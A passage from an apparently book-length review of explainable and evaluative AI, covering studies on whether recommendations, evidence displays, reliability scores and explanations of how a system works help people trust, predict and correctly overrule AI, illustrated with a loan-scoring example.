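Tim Miller, who led the 2017 paper on researchers building explanations for themselves, thinks the problem begins with the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to decide and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against that option and any others you raise. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster.

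Miller calls the Prudence approach evaluative AI. In an illustrative design for diagnosing skin cancer, the system narrows seven possible conditions to three, then lets the doctor explore each one and make the diagnosis. It lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for basal cell carcinoma, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

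By this standard, Dorsch and Moll's quasi-partner is a form of Bluster, because its template includes a recommendation, a reason for it and the conditions under which it would change, but no evidence against it. Miller calls this kind of explanation persuasive, because it justifies the machine's answer and doesn't help people develop their own.

Setting out the evidence on both sides can also mislead people. If the display leaves out the baseline, the points in the refused applicant's favour slightly outweigh the point against, as they do in the feature graph.

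The same trap exists in "weight of evidence", a method that Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used to build an evaluative system. The weight that a fact x gives to a hypothesis h is:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 30% of borrowers who repay have debts above $30,000, compared with 60% of those who default. A debt that large therefore counts against repayment, with a weight of log(0.3/0.6), or −0.69. But if 80 of every 100 borrowers repay, then 24 repayers and 12 defaulters have debts that large. A borrower with a large debt is still twice as likely to repay as to default, so the officer needs to know the starting odds as well as the evidence.

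*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applied weight of evidence to images of skin lesions, but few other working systems exist. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) counted only a handful of approaches and proposed a new one, in which a network of weighted arguments ranks the options. In their medical illustration, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change the weight of a symptom or add evidence. Because the network produces the ranking, explanations drawn from it reflect how the options were actually ranked, though the weights could still be wrong. Miller warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might make people fixate on the likeliest, and the top of a ranked list could have the same effect.

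### Tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price band. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
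|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what turned out to be true. People who saw evidence on every option had the best score, by a small but statistically significant margin.

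The result depends partly on the model being so poor. Compared with people who saw the prediction, those who saw evidence on every option avoided about 21 more of every 100 wrong predictions but missed about 7 more of every 100 correct ones. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, they would make more correct decisions seeing its prediction than seeing the evidence. Evidence can also mislead people when no recommendation is shown. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone chose medium, but the true price was high.

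Kornowicz (2024; journal version 2025), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The evaluative group could click to see evidence for and against, based on SHAP. Their average Brier score was the worst of five groups, at 0.230, and people who saw only the model's probability had the best, at 0.173, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round, which supports Miller's own worry that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. Kornowicz notes that the participants were laypeople, whereas Miller had in mind experts with time to think and a lot at stake.

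Accuracy may hide other effects of a recommendation. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart (d′) from how much evidence they require before saying yes (c):

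d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that people detect, F is the share of false ones they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a loan officer working alone refuses 80% of the applicants who would default and 20% of those who would repay. With recommendations, the officer refuses 90% and 34%. If the two kinds of applicant are equally common, accuracy hardly changes (80% and 78%), and d′ is about 1.7 in both cases. But c falls from 0 to −0.43, and the officer refuses many more applicants who would repay.

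Benk and Miller found such a shift. People who saw recommendations required less evidence than people with no AI, though overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The drop in c was 0.19 for a bare recommendation and 0.34 for one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, the version most like Dorsch and Moll's template. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those with no AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation. People without recommendations were cautious to begin with, so accepting a little less evidence could have been an improvement if missing a theme was as bad as seeing one that wasn't there.

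Hospital clinicians seem to value being able to check a system against their own judgement. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months following the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Attempts to explain the model's inner workings did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of its predictions, which they could compare with their own assessments, won their trust. The study involved three clinicians and nine infants and did not test whether the trust was warranted. Because the clinicians saw the system's predictions, the study is better evidence for helping people evaluate predictions than for hiding them.

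Withholding a good system's recommendations can make its users less accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in diagnosis, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the AI as a second opinion and 85% when they used it as a first opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%. The trial didn't include an evaluative system, so it can't show whether evidence without a recommendation would have helped the clinicians as much.

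## The case for trusting tested performance without explanation

In that trial, the AI alone scored higher than the clinicians did in any condition, and a hospital could learn this from the results without knowing how the AI reached a diagnosis. Some philosophers and engineers think trust should rest on this kind of evidence, because tested performance provides better grounds for trusting a system than an explanation does.

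Lee and See offer some support for this view when they compare automation to large organisations. Managers who can't watch every employee have to rely on trust instead of close supervision. If users similarly rely on trust instead of fully understanding a machine, a designer who insists that they understand it first removes much of the reason for trust.

### How operators' trust followed a machine's faults

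Much of the early evidence on trust in automation comes from simulated pasteurisation plants. In an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, operators could run the plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers, and the plant sometimes developed faults. The researchers traced changes in operators' trust to how well the plant performed and whether a fault had occurred. They also derived a "trust transfer function", an equation for how trust at one moment depends on earlier events. It can represent a loss of trust that lasts longer than the fault that caused it.

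Lee and Moray suggested that operators choosing between automatic and manual control consider both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own ability to run the plant. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that when a disturbance interfered with manual control, very few operators switched to the automatic controllers. The rest carried on by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. When a fault disabled the automatic controllers instead, operators did switch to manual control. A loan officer who hasn't seen both their own record and the system's could make the same mistake, overruling a system that is right on 80% of applications when their own judgement is right on only 70%.

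In two further experiments, published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they distrusted it.

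In these respects, the operators behaved much as supporters of tested performance would hope. But the more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Someone who stops checking a machine because of its good record will be slow to notice when its performance gets worse.

Muir and Moray also found that trust begins as faith and only later comes to depend on evidence. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. People may therefore judge a machine by its behaviour from an early stage. This doesn't establish that they should, which is a philosophical question.

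### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) says that doctors often can't justify their recommendations by the principles of medicine and the causes of disease, as some demand that medical AI systems do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises people's moods. When knowledge of causes is this patchy, London argues, being able to produce a result and check it can matter more than explaining how it comes about.

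A plausible mechanism can mislead even doctors. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

The comparison with medicine also sets a high standard for AI. A drug trial compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who don't. A typical test of an AI model only measures how often its outputs match known answers, which is like showing that a drug suppresses irregular heartbeats without showing that it saves lives. To match the evidence for a drug, a bank would have to compare lending decisions made with an AI system to those made without it.

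### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a tree outside is justified in believing it is there, even if they don't know how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version of this view, computational reliabilism, to medical AI. They argue that doctors can have good reason to trust a reliable system's results even if no human could follow the computation.

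Their theory uses four kinds of evidence. The first is verification and validation, in which engineers check that the software does what they designed it to do and that its results match the real world. The second is robustness, meaning whether the results hold up when the data or assumptions change. The third is the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the fourth is expert knowledge. Expert knowledge may still depend on some understanding of the mechanism, because an expert has to know something about how a type of model works to judge that it suits a problem.

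Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that critics have mostly questioned whether reliability can replace transparency. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends the theory as "externalist". People who appeal to transparency look for justification in the algorithm's functions and variables, while Durán looks outside the algorithm. Externalists in philosophy also hold that a person can have a justified belief without being able to say what justifies it. On this view, thorough testing could justify a loan officer's belief in a recommendation even if the officer had never seen the test results. However, the officer would still not know which recommendations to overrule.

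### Behavior certificates

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings and the reasons for its predictions, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors, for example, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

Shen begins with a "trust contract", which specifies what someone trusts a model to do, on what kinds of input, and what counts as success. A bank's contract might require the loan system to be right on at least 75% of next year's self-employed applicants. The system's trustworthiness is then a probability:

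P(the model fulfils the contract | B)

B is a collection of "behavior certificates", each pairing evidence with a conclusion about how the model will behave. One for the loan system might be "right on 60 of 100 self-employed applicants last year, so likely to be right on about 60% of similar applicants". Shen would mark each certificate out of five for correctness, relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof might score five for correctness but only one or two for each of the others.

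Some certificates come from running a model and others from its design. If developers constrain the loan model so that more debt can never raise the score, they can certify this without running it. Certificates based on design rely on some knowledge of the model's structure, so Shen's position is less opposed to such knowledge than it first appears.

The central argument, from Shen, rests on four levels of access to a model. People at level 0 don't know that the model exists, and people at level 1 know about it but have limited ability to run it. At level 2 they can run it as often as they like, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Because people at level 2 can test the model on any data and collect certificates, Shen concludes that level 2 is sufficient for trust and level 3 is unnecessary. Looking inside a complicated model isn't sufficient on its own either, just as programmers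 still need to test complicated software no matter how carefully they have read the code.

Running a model as often as you like doesn't show whether its outputs are right. A bank could run a loan system on 10,000 old applications, but to check the refusals it would have to lend to a random sample of the people the system would refuse, and accept the losses.

A loan officer is also likely to be at level 1, and so has to use certificates that other people prepare. Shen accepts this and compares developers to lawyers who present evidence to a jury. But a jury also hears from a lawyer on the other side. A supplier that writes all the certificates for its own product has an incentive to choose flattering ones, so the bank would need someone independent to do some of the testing.

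### Communicating reliability scores

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that telling people how reliable a system is makes moral trust in it unnecessary. They think that trusting someone morally means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. Many policies recommend "trustworthy AI", but Dorsch and Deroy think it is unethical to encourage moral trust in a machine, because a machine can't deserve it. People need moral trust when they don't know how well someone will perform, for instance at a new task. If a model has been trained and tested on cases with known answers, people can look up its performance instead.

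"Metacognitive" in Dorsch and Deroy's title refers to the ability to judge the quality of one's own information and act accordingly, as when a student rechecks an answer that feels doubtful. They want reliability scores to play a similar role for someone using a machine.

One of the scores they mention is F1. Suppose the bank tests the loan system by lending to 100 applicants regardless of its recommendations, and 20 of them default. The system had recommended refusing 28 of the 100, including 14 of the defaulters. Its precision, the share of its refusals that were right, is 14/28, or 50%. Its recall, the share of defaulters it caught, is 14/20, or 70%. F1 combines the two:

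F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.58

The system was right about 80 of the 100 applicants (14 defaulters and 66 people who repaid). A system that approved everybody would also have been right about 80 but would have caught no defaulters, so accuracy alone can be misleading. F1 would be the same if precision were 70% and recall 50% instead of the reverse, but the bank would turn away fewer good customers and lend to more defaulters. Somebody has to choose which score the officer sees, and the officer has to trust that choice.

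The analogy with metacognition also fits F1 poorly, because the student doubts one answer while F1, like accuracy, describes a whole system. Dorsch and Moll say their argument does not depend on whether a score is global, like these, or local, but only a local score, given for a single output, could help the officer identify which refusals to question.

Dorsch co-wrote both of these papers in 2024. One argues against trustworthy AI, and the other explains how to make AI seem epistemically trustworthy. Dorsch and Moll respond to the apparent conflict by saying that the first paper is about moral trust and theirs is about epistemic trust, which relies only on the system's ability to find relevant statistical patterns. Dorsch's personal website, *John's Research*, lists a forthcoming paper with Moll and Deroy called "Why We Need Epistemically, Not Morally, Trustworthy AI".

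This distinction removes the conflict over the word "trustworthy", but a disagreement remains over what users need. Under the quasi-partner theory, users need reasons and counterfactuals as well as confidence. If reliability scores already allow optimal calibration, as Dorsch and Deroy argue, it is unclear what reasons and counterfactuals would add. The two papers are easier to reconcile if scores make moral trust unnecessary but can't by themselves show an officer when to overrule a recommendation.

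### Changed conditions and unusual cases

A good record is weaker evidence once conditions change. Suppose the loan system is right on 85% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones. If 80 of every 100 applicants are salaried, it is right on 68 of them and 12 of the others, or 80% overall. If half of the applicants are self-employed the following year, its accuracy falls to 72.5% with no change to the model. A recession could lower it further by changing who repays. Shen describes researchers who tested early medical models on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that they would work at another.

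Supporters of tested performance can reply that the bank should keep testing the system, just as health authorities watch for side effects after approving a drug. But loans take years to default, and by then the bank may have made thousands of bad ones. Knowing how the system works can warn loan officers before any loans fail. An officer who knows that it judges self-employed applicants on their latest year's income will be wary of those who have just had an unusually good year.

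Shen agrees that looking inside a model is a good way to find its weaknesses, often with little data. Researchers found that one image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, which was enough to predict that it would do badly on pictures of the sauce without a spoon. It is much harder to show from a model's internals that the model will do well.

Averages are also a poor guide to individual cases. An officer assessing a self-employed applicant should go by the 60% figure, not the 80%. But the applicant may also be a dentist with a large debt and a new practice, and the system's accuracy may differ for each of these groups. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. The process behind any judgement can be classified in many ways, each with a different success rate, and it is unclear which rate matters.

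Narrower groups of past applicants are more relevant but contain fewer cases. If the system was right on 30 of 50 similar applicants, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%. Model confidence has the same problem, because the bank has few past cases of unusual applicants to check it against.

General-purpose language models are even harder to judge by their record, because people use them for so many tasks. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) draws on the philosophy of trust to argue that generative AI does not meet the conditions for being a trustworthy source of information. A reliabilist could respond by testing a language model on one task, such as summarising loan applications, and trusting it only for that task.

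### People who want a reason

An accuracy of 80% might justify the bank in relying on the system, but the applicant may still feel entitled to know why the bank refused them. London's comparison with medicine is less helpful here, because patients who take lithium have usually agreed to it and expect to benefit, whereas the refused applicant has done neither. Supporters of tested performance can accept that fairness or the law requires the bank to give the applicant a reason, and still deny that the officer needs one to trust the system.

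Science has a similar problem with accountability. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) points out that scientists depend on work they can't check, so they need to trust people who can answer for it. Koskinen argues that nobody can properly answer for the workings of an opaque AI system.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a brain scan, years of training and a record of accurate diagnoses, but can't be sure that nothing else influenced the judgement. Peters thinks that if scientists accept this from a person, they can accept something similar from AI.

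The example doesn't show that a track record is sufficient, because the plaques are a reason for the diagnosis. Peters lists reliable performance as only one of several conditions for trusting the developers of an AI system. Another is that explanations of the system's outputs should be understandable and sufficiently faithful to how it works.

Even a well-tested system will sometimes harm people, and it may make errors that no human would. *Trustworthy AI* argues that the usual ways of assigning blame are inadequate for such errors, and that people should be able to receive compensation without anyone first having to establish who was at fault. Compensation would help the victims but would not tell them what went wrong.

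### Whether a track record is a mental model

An officer who has learned from a system's record that it is wrong on about four in ten self-employed applicants already has a functional mental model of it, including a rough picture of its error boundary. Studying the record is therefore one way to acquire a mental model. Shen comes close to saying this, since in Shen's account understanding a model's internals contributes to trust only by helping people predict its behaviour.

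A single accuracy figure hardly counts as a mental model, because it doesn't distinguish one application from another. A detailed test report doesn't count either until somebody has learned what is in it. Computational reliabilists can still disagree with the theory of mental models, arguing that an officer is justified in relying on a system that a competent regulator has approved, even if the officer has no mental model of it.

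For officers who know the system's record, the remaining dispute is whether also knowing how the system works helps them. It probably helps little when the task is stable and the record includes thousands of checked cases, and more when the record is short or conditions have changed.

The bank also relies on the officer and the system together, and update experiments by Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate system doesn't guarantee better joint decisions. Anyone who thinks trust should be based on tested performance should therefore want to test officers working with the system, both with and without explanations.

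## Does knowing how a system works help people predict it?

If the theory of mental models is right, a loan officer who learns how the scoring system works should get better at predicting its recommendations. Researchers tested this idea on simple machines long before anyone tried to explain a neural network.

### A control panel from *Star Trek*

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make a light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. Everyone learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half of the participants first learned a fictional account of how the panel worked inside, in which it fired the "phasers" of the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to two accumulators, either of which could feed the phaser bank. They studied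 a diagram of the parts and had to pass a quiz on it.

The people who had studied the diagram learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the others. In later tests, they carried out a correct procedure 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. The researchers had put wasteful steps into some of the procedures. A week later, the diagram group skipped those steps in 48% of the cases where they could, and the others did so in 16%.

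Learning the diagram took about 19 minutes and saved less than 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so it had not saved time overall by the end of training. The diagram group was also much more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, wrongly concluding that the device could not be made to work. In one malfunction, a light showed that the main accumulator was fine, so the fault had to be in the phaser bank, but most people in both groups tried the other accumulator anyway. After a week, only 11% of the diagram group's responses to this fault were correct, compared with 21% of the other group's.

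In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five with the diagram found a first working sequence in an average of 7.4 actions, when the minimum was 7. Four of the five without it took an average of 26 actions to find a sequence that needed only 5. The gap closed with practice, and on their last run through the malfunctions both groups needed about eight actions per problem.

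Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, then investigated which part of the lesson had helped. Thirty people received different parts of it before trying to work the panel:

| What people learned first | Average actions per problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside | 24.3 |
| The story and the physics of phasers | 17.7 |
| How the controls connect to the parts | 6.3 |
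| The story and the connections | 6.3 |

The physics lesson covered antimatter, dilithium crystals and the storage of energy in rings. It made no statistically significant difference, although only five people received it alone. Knowing which switch controlled the flow of power to which part did help. Kieras and Bovair had already concluded that useful knowledge of how a device works can be "very superficial and incomplete", as long as it lets the user work out what to do.

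For the loan officer, the equivalent of knowing the connections would be knowing which facts about an applicant the system uses and whether each one raises or lowers the score. The logistic function is more like the dilithium crystals. These experiments therefore support a modest version of the theory of mental models, in which people benefit from a sketch of how the things they can see and change affect the output. But the panel was an easy case, because it had only a handful of controls and always behaved as the diagram showed, whereas no diagram of that size would describe a neural network.

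### Fifteen minutes on a music recommender

For their 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues built a system closer to modern AI, an internet radio station that picked songs by artists similar to those the listener named. Listeners could adjust its choices, for instance by asking for something more energetic. All 62 participants had a lesson on the controls. Half had another 15 minutes on how the program worked, such as how it judged whether two artists were similar from the words people used to describe their music. Everyone then used the station at home for five days.

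The researchers measured understanding with six questions. For each one, participants read a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and chose which of four actions would best achieve it. The group with the extra lesson scored significantly higher, both at the start and five days later. Only one of the 62 participants had a background in computer science, so the result counts against Dorsch and Moll's worry that lay users can't understand this sort of explanation. But a human tutor gave the lesson, with slides and demonstrations, and a printed explanation might not have worked as well.

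Some of what people learned was again what a control does. A listener who knows how the program uses words can see that a rare word, such as "Merseybeat", will steer it better than a common one, such as "oldies". But a higher score did not make listeners more satisfied with their playlists. Those whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers.

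Neither group's understanding improved significantly with use, whereas people had learned to work the phaser panel by practice alone. Feedback may explain the difference. People using the panel could see within seconds whether its light flashed, while a listener who hears a disappointing song can't easily tell which instruction caused it. A loan officer sees the system's recommendation at once, so practice could teach them to predict recommendations, though perhaps not to spot the wrong ones.

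In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tried to separate two meanings of the advice to "explain more". They call an explanation sound if what it includes is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. Seventeen people listened to songs recommended by a program and read explanations on paper. The program chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The most sound explanations showed a sample of these trees, and the least sound attributed each choice to a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations added an overview of the whole process, from the listener's favourite artists to the final list.

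People who received explanations that were both accurate and complete gave three of the four best accounts of how the program worked. Some of the worst accounts came from people whose explanations were accurate but incomplete. Participants who saw the real decision trees seem to have focused on them, and were less likely to understand how the program had chosen the artists. People whose explanations were complete but inaccurate did better, though the three participants who trusted their explanations least were in this group. One of them couldn't understand why the program "keeps going back to" loudness.

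Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a sheet listing everything it used. A loan officer could similarly assume that a scoring system had considered an applicant's savings when it had no data on them. Each group had only four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. The researchers also scored what participants said about the program rather than asking them to predict its next song.

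### Why two studies of anchors disagree

A more direct test of simulatability is to show people an input and ask them to predict the model's output. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2018 with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In one task, the students looked at ten of a model's predictions about people's incomes, then tried to predict its output for new people. They tried again after seeing one explanation, and again after a second. Some saw anchors, which are if-then rules, and others saw LIME's weighted features. The researchers told the students to answer only if they were very confident, and to choose "I don't know" otherwise.

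Anchors did very well on the measure that the team emphasised, which was how often people were right when they answered. But people with anchors also answered less often. The last column of the table estimates how they would have done if they had tossed a coin whenever they chose "I don't know":

| Income task | Answered | Right when they answered | Right overall, with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
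| No explanation | 80% | 55% | 54% |
| One LIME explanation | 89% | 68% | 66% |
| One anchor | 43% | 100% | 72% |
| Two LIME explanations | 79% | 90% | 81% |
| Two anchors | 62% | 87% | 73% |

Anchors do better than LIME in the last column after one explanation, but worse after two. Anchors helped most by preventing confident mistakes, because people can tell when a rule applies. People shown one anchor also took 13 seconds per prediction, less than half as long as people shown one LIME explanation.

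Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a stricter test with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal compared four kinds of explanation (LIME, anchors, prototypes and step-by-step paths to a counterfactual) and a combination of all four, using data on incomes and film reviews. In one version, participants studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the other version, they saw an input and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for a changed version of the input.

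Participants had to answer every question. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so nobody could do well just by working out the true answer and assuming the model would give it. Because people saw the same examples both times, any improvement should have come from the explanations.

Accuracy improved little overall, and only two gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by about 11 percentage points, from a starting average of 71%, and prototypes raised accuracy by about 10 points when people had to predict the effect of a change. Combining all four methods added almost nothing on incomes. Even the two significant gains call for some caution, because the researchers made 20 such comparisons and chance alone would produce about one "significant" result. Anchors raised accuracy on incomes by 5 points, with a margin of error of almost 9 points either way. The true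 effect could therefore be a useful benefit or none, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

Dorsch and Moll attribute the disagreement to the "if" and "then" labels, which only the first study used. They think such labels prompt people to apply modus ponens, the basic logical step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". The labels may have made some difference, but the design of the tasks explains more of the disagreement. Hase and Bansal also made people answer when P was false, and modus ponens doesn't help in those cases.

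In one example, the model rated a film review as positive, and the anchor, an if-then rule, gave a single condition, the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the model's output for a version that said "teary" instead and had two other words changed. The rule no longer applied, so it couldn't help them, and labelling its parts would not have changed that. Only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right after people had seen explanations of various kinds. Wording also can't explain why most of the other methods helped so little in the same experiment, since they don't use if-then rules.

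Differences in training probably matter less. Ribeiro's students knew some machine learning, while some of Hase and Bansal's may have known only statistics, but Hase and Bansal screened theirs to make sure they understood the explanations and the test. Neither group resembled loan officers. Hase and Bansal required a quantitative background because the explanations involved conditional probabilities, so their weak results came from people better prepared than a typical deployer.

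### Apartment prices and a model with two features

Explanations like these only approximate what a complicated model does. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula, similar to the one for the invented loan. The formula used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and only some participants could see the weights as well as the result. For typical apartments the predictions were the same in every condition, so only the presentation differed.

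In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the two-feature formula with its weights were best at guessing the model's predictions. This is the clearest evidence that a how-it-works explanation can help lay people predict a system. But the benefit depended on the formula being short, since people who saw all eight features with their weights were worse at predicting the model than those in the other conditions, including those who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people, which used prices more typical of the United States, gave the same results.

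The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overvalued, such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 to the predicted price for each bathroom. Participants could have noticed that this apartment was odd and lowered their own estimates, but those who could see the weights lowered them less than those who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights also made people's final estimates less accurate.

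Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they gave some participants a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better in the third experiment, where they estimated each price themselves before seeing the model. A bank could similarly flag unusual applicants, or ask officers to form a view before they see the score.

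Presenting the detail gradually may also help. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a 2026 study, compared short and detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. People who received the detailed version all at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who read a summary. Those who could open it step by step took in much more of it, and reported about the same mental effort as those who read summaries. Participants found the summaries more comfortable, so a bank that asked its officers which version they liked might choose the one they learn less from.

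### Overrating one's own understanding

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion of explanatory depth, asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out how the devices worked, the participants lowered their ratings because they had noticed gaps in their understanding.

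Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop with AI explanations in 2021. Their participants had no technical background and studied SHAP explanations of individual predictions to form a picture of the whole model. After the researchers tested them on the model, participants thought they understood it less well than they had thought before the test.

In the radio experiment, listeners who had learned only the controls became more confident over time without understanding the program significantly better. At first, they rated their confidence that they understood it at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had the extra lesson. Five days later, their rating had risen to 5.25, about level with the other group. Hase and Bansal's participants rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did", but these ratings did not predict whether they would answer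 correctly. This is another reason to test officers' understanding with prediction tasks instead of asking them to rate it.

An accurate explanation can also lead people to a false conclusion. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to prevent this. Suppose the loan officer reads that the system would have approved the applicant if the debt had been $24,000. The officer might infer that the system refuses everyone who owes more, when it would approve an applicant with a debt of $32,000, seven years in the job and an income of $70,000. A second counterfactual, about income, would correct the mistake.

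### Language models and agents

A language model can't be reduced to a short formula, but it can write an explanation of any answer it gives. In 2025 Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues examined whether such explanations help people predict what the model will do when the input changes. The explanations helped with news summaries but left a lot of room for improvement with medical suggestions, which people have more need to predict.

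Mark Steyvers and colleagues, also in 2025, asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. This fits Dorsch and Moll's emphasis on confidence better than it fits the theory of mental models, because people learned nothing from the new wording about how the model worked.

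With agents, users have to predict actions as well as answers. The programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent can't read certain files would benefit from a list of the files and tools it can reach and the settings that restrict it, and doesn't need a lesson on neural networks. Such a list is much like the diagram of the phaser panel. It shows what the agent can do but is less useful for predicting what it will do, because the panel did the same thing every time someone pressed a given button and an agent may not be as consistent.

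### Which knowledge helps, and whom

The knowledge that helps users predict a system is knowledge of how the things they can see or change affect its output. This knowledge helps most when the system is simple enough for a person to trace those effects, and when the user is new to it or faces a situation they haven't practised. A loan officer in their first week would probably benefit from learning that the system uses three facts and ignores savings. After several hundred applications, they may predict its ordinary recommendations just as well without the lesson, and would need it mainly for unusual applicants.

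General principles of machine learning are much less useful to this officer. They may help a developer, who has to change the system as well as predict it, but none of these experiments tested developers doing that work. None tested professionals on a system in their own field, either. The evidence for teaching loan officers how their system works therefore comes from people who had never assessed a loan, mostly students and online workers.

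The officer also needs to notice when a recommendation is wrong, as well as predict it. People who saw the two-feature formula could tell that the model would put a high price on an apartment with three bathrooms. But to see that the price was wrong, they had to think about apartments, and the formula seems to have distracted them from doing so.

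## Do explanations help people rely on a system at the right times?

People who can predict a system may still follow its mistakes, and an explanation can make this more likely. In experiments that Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more, even when this trust was unwarranted.

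The theory of mental models, as Dorsch and Moll state it, predicts this rise in trust. But Hoffman and colleagues hoped explanations would lower trust in poor systems. Here, explaining the aid's weaknesses seems to have made its errors easier to forgive.

### Trust, reliance and decisions

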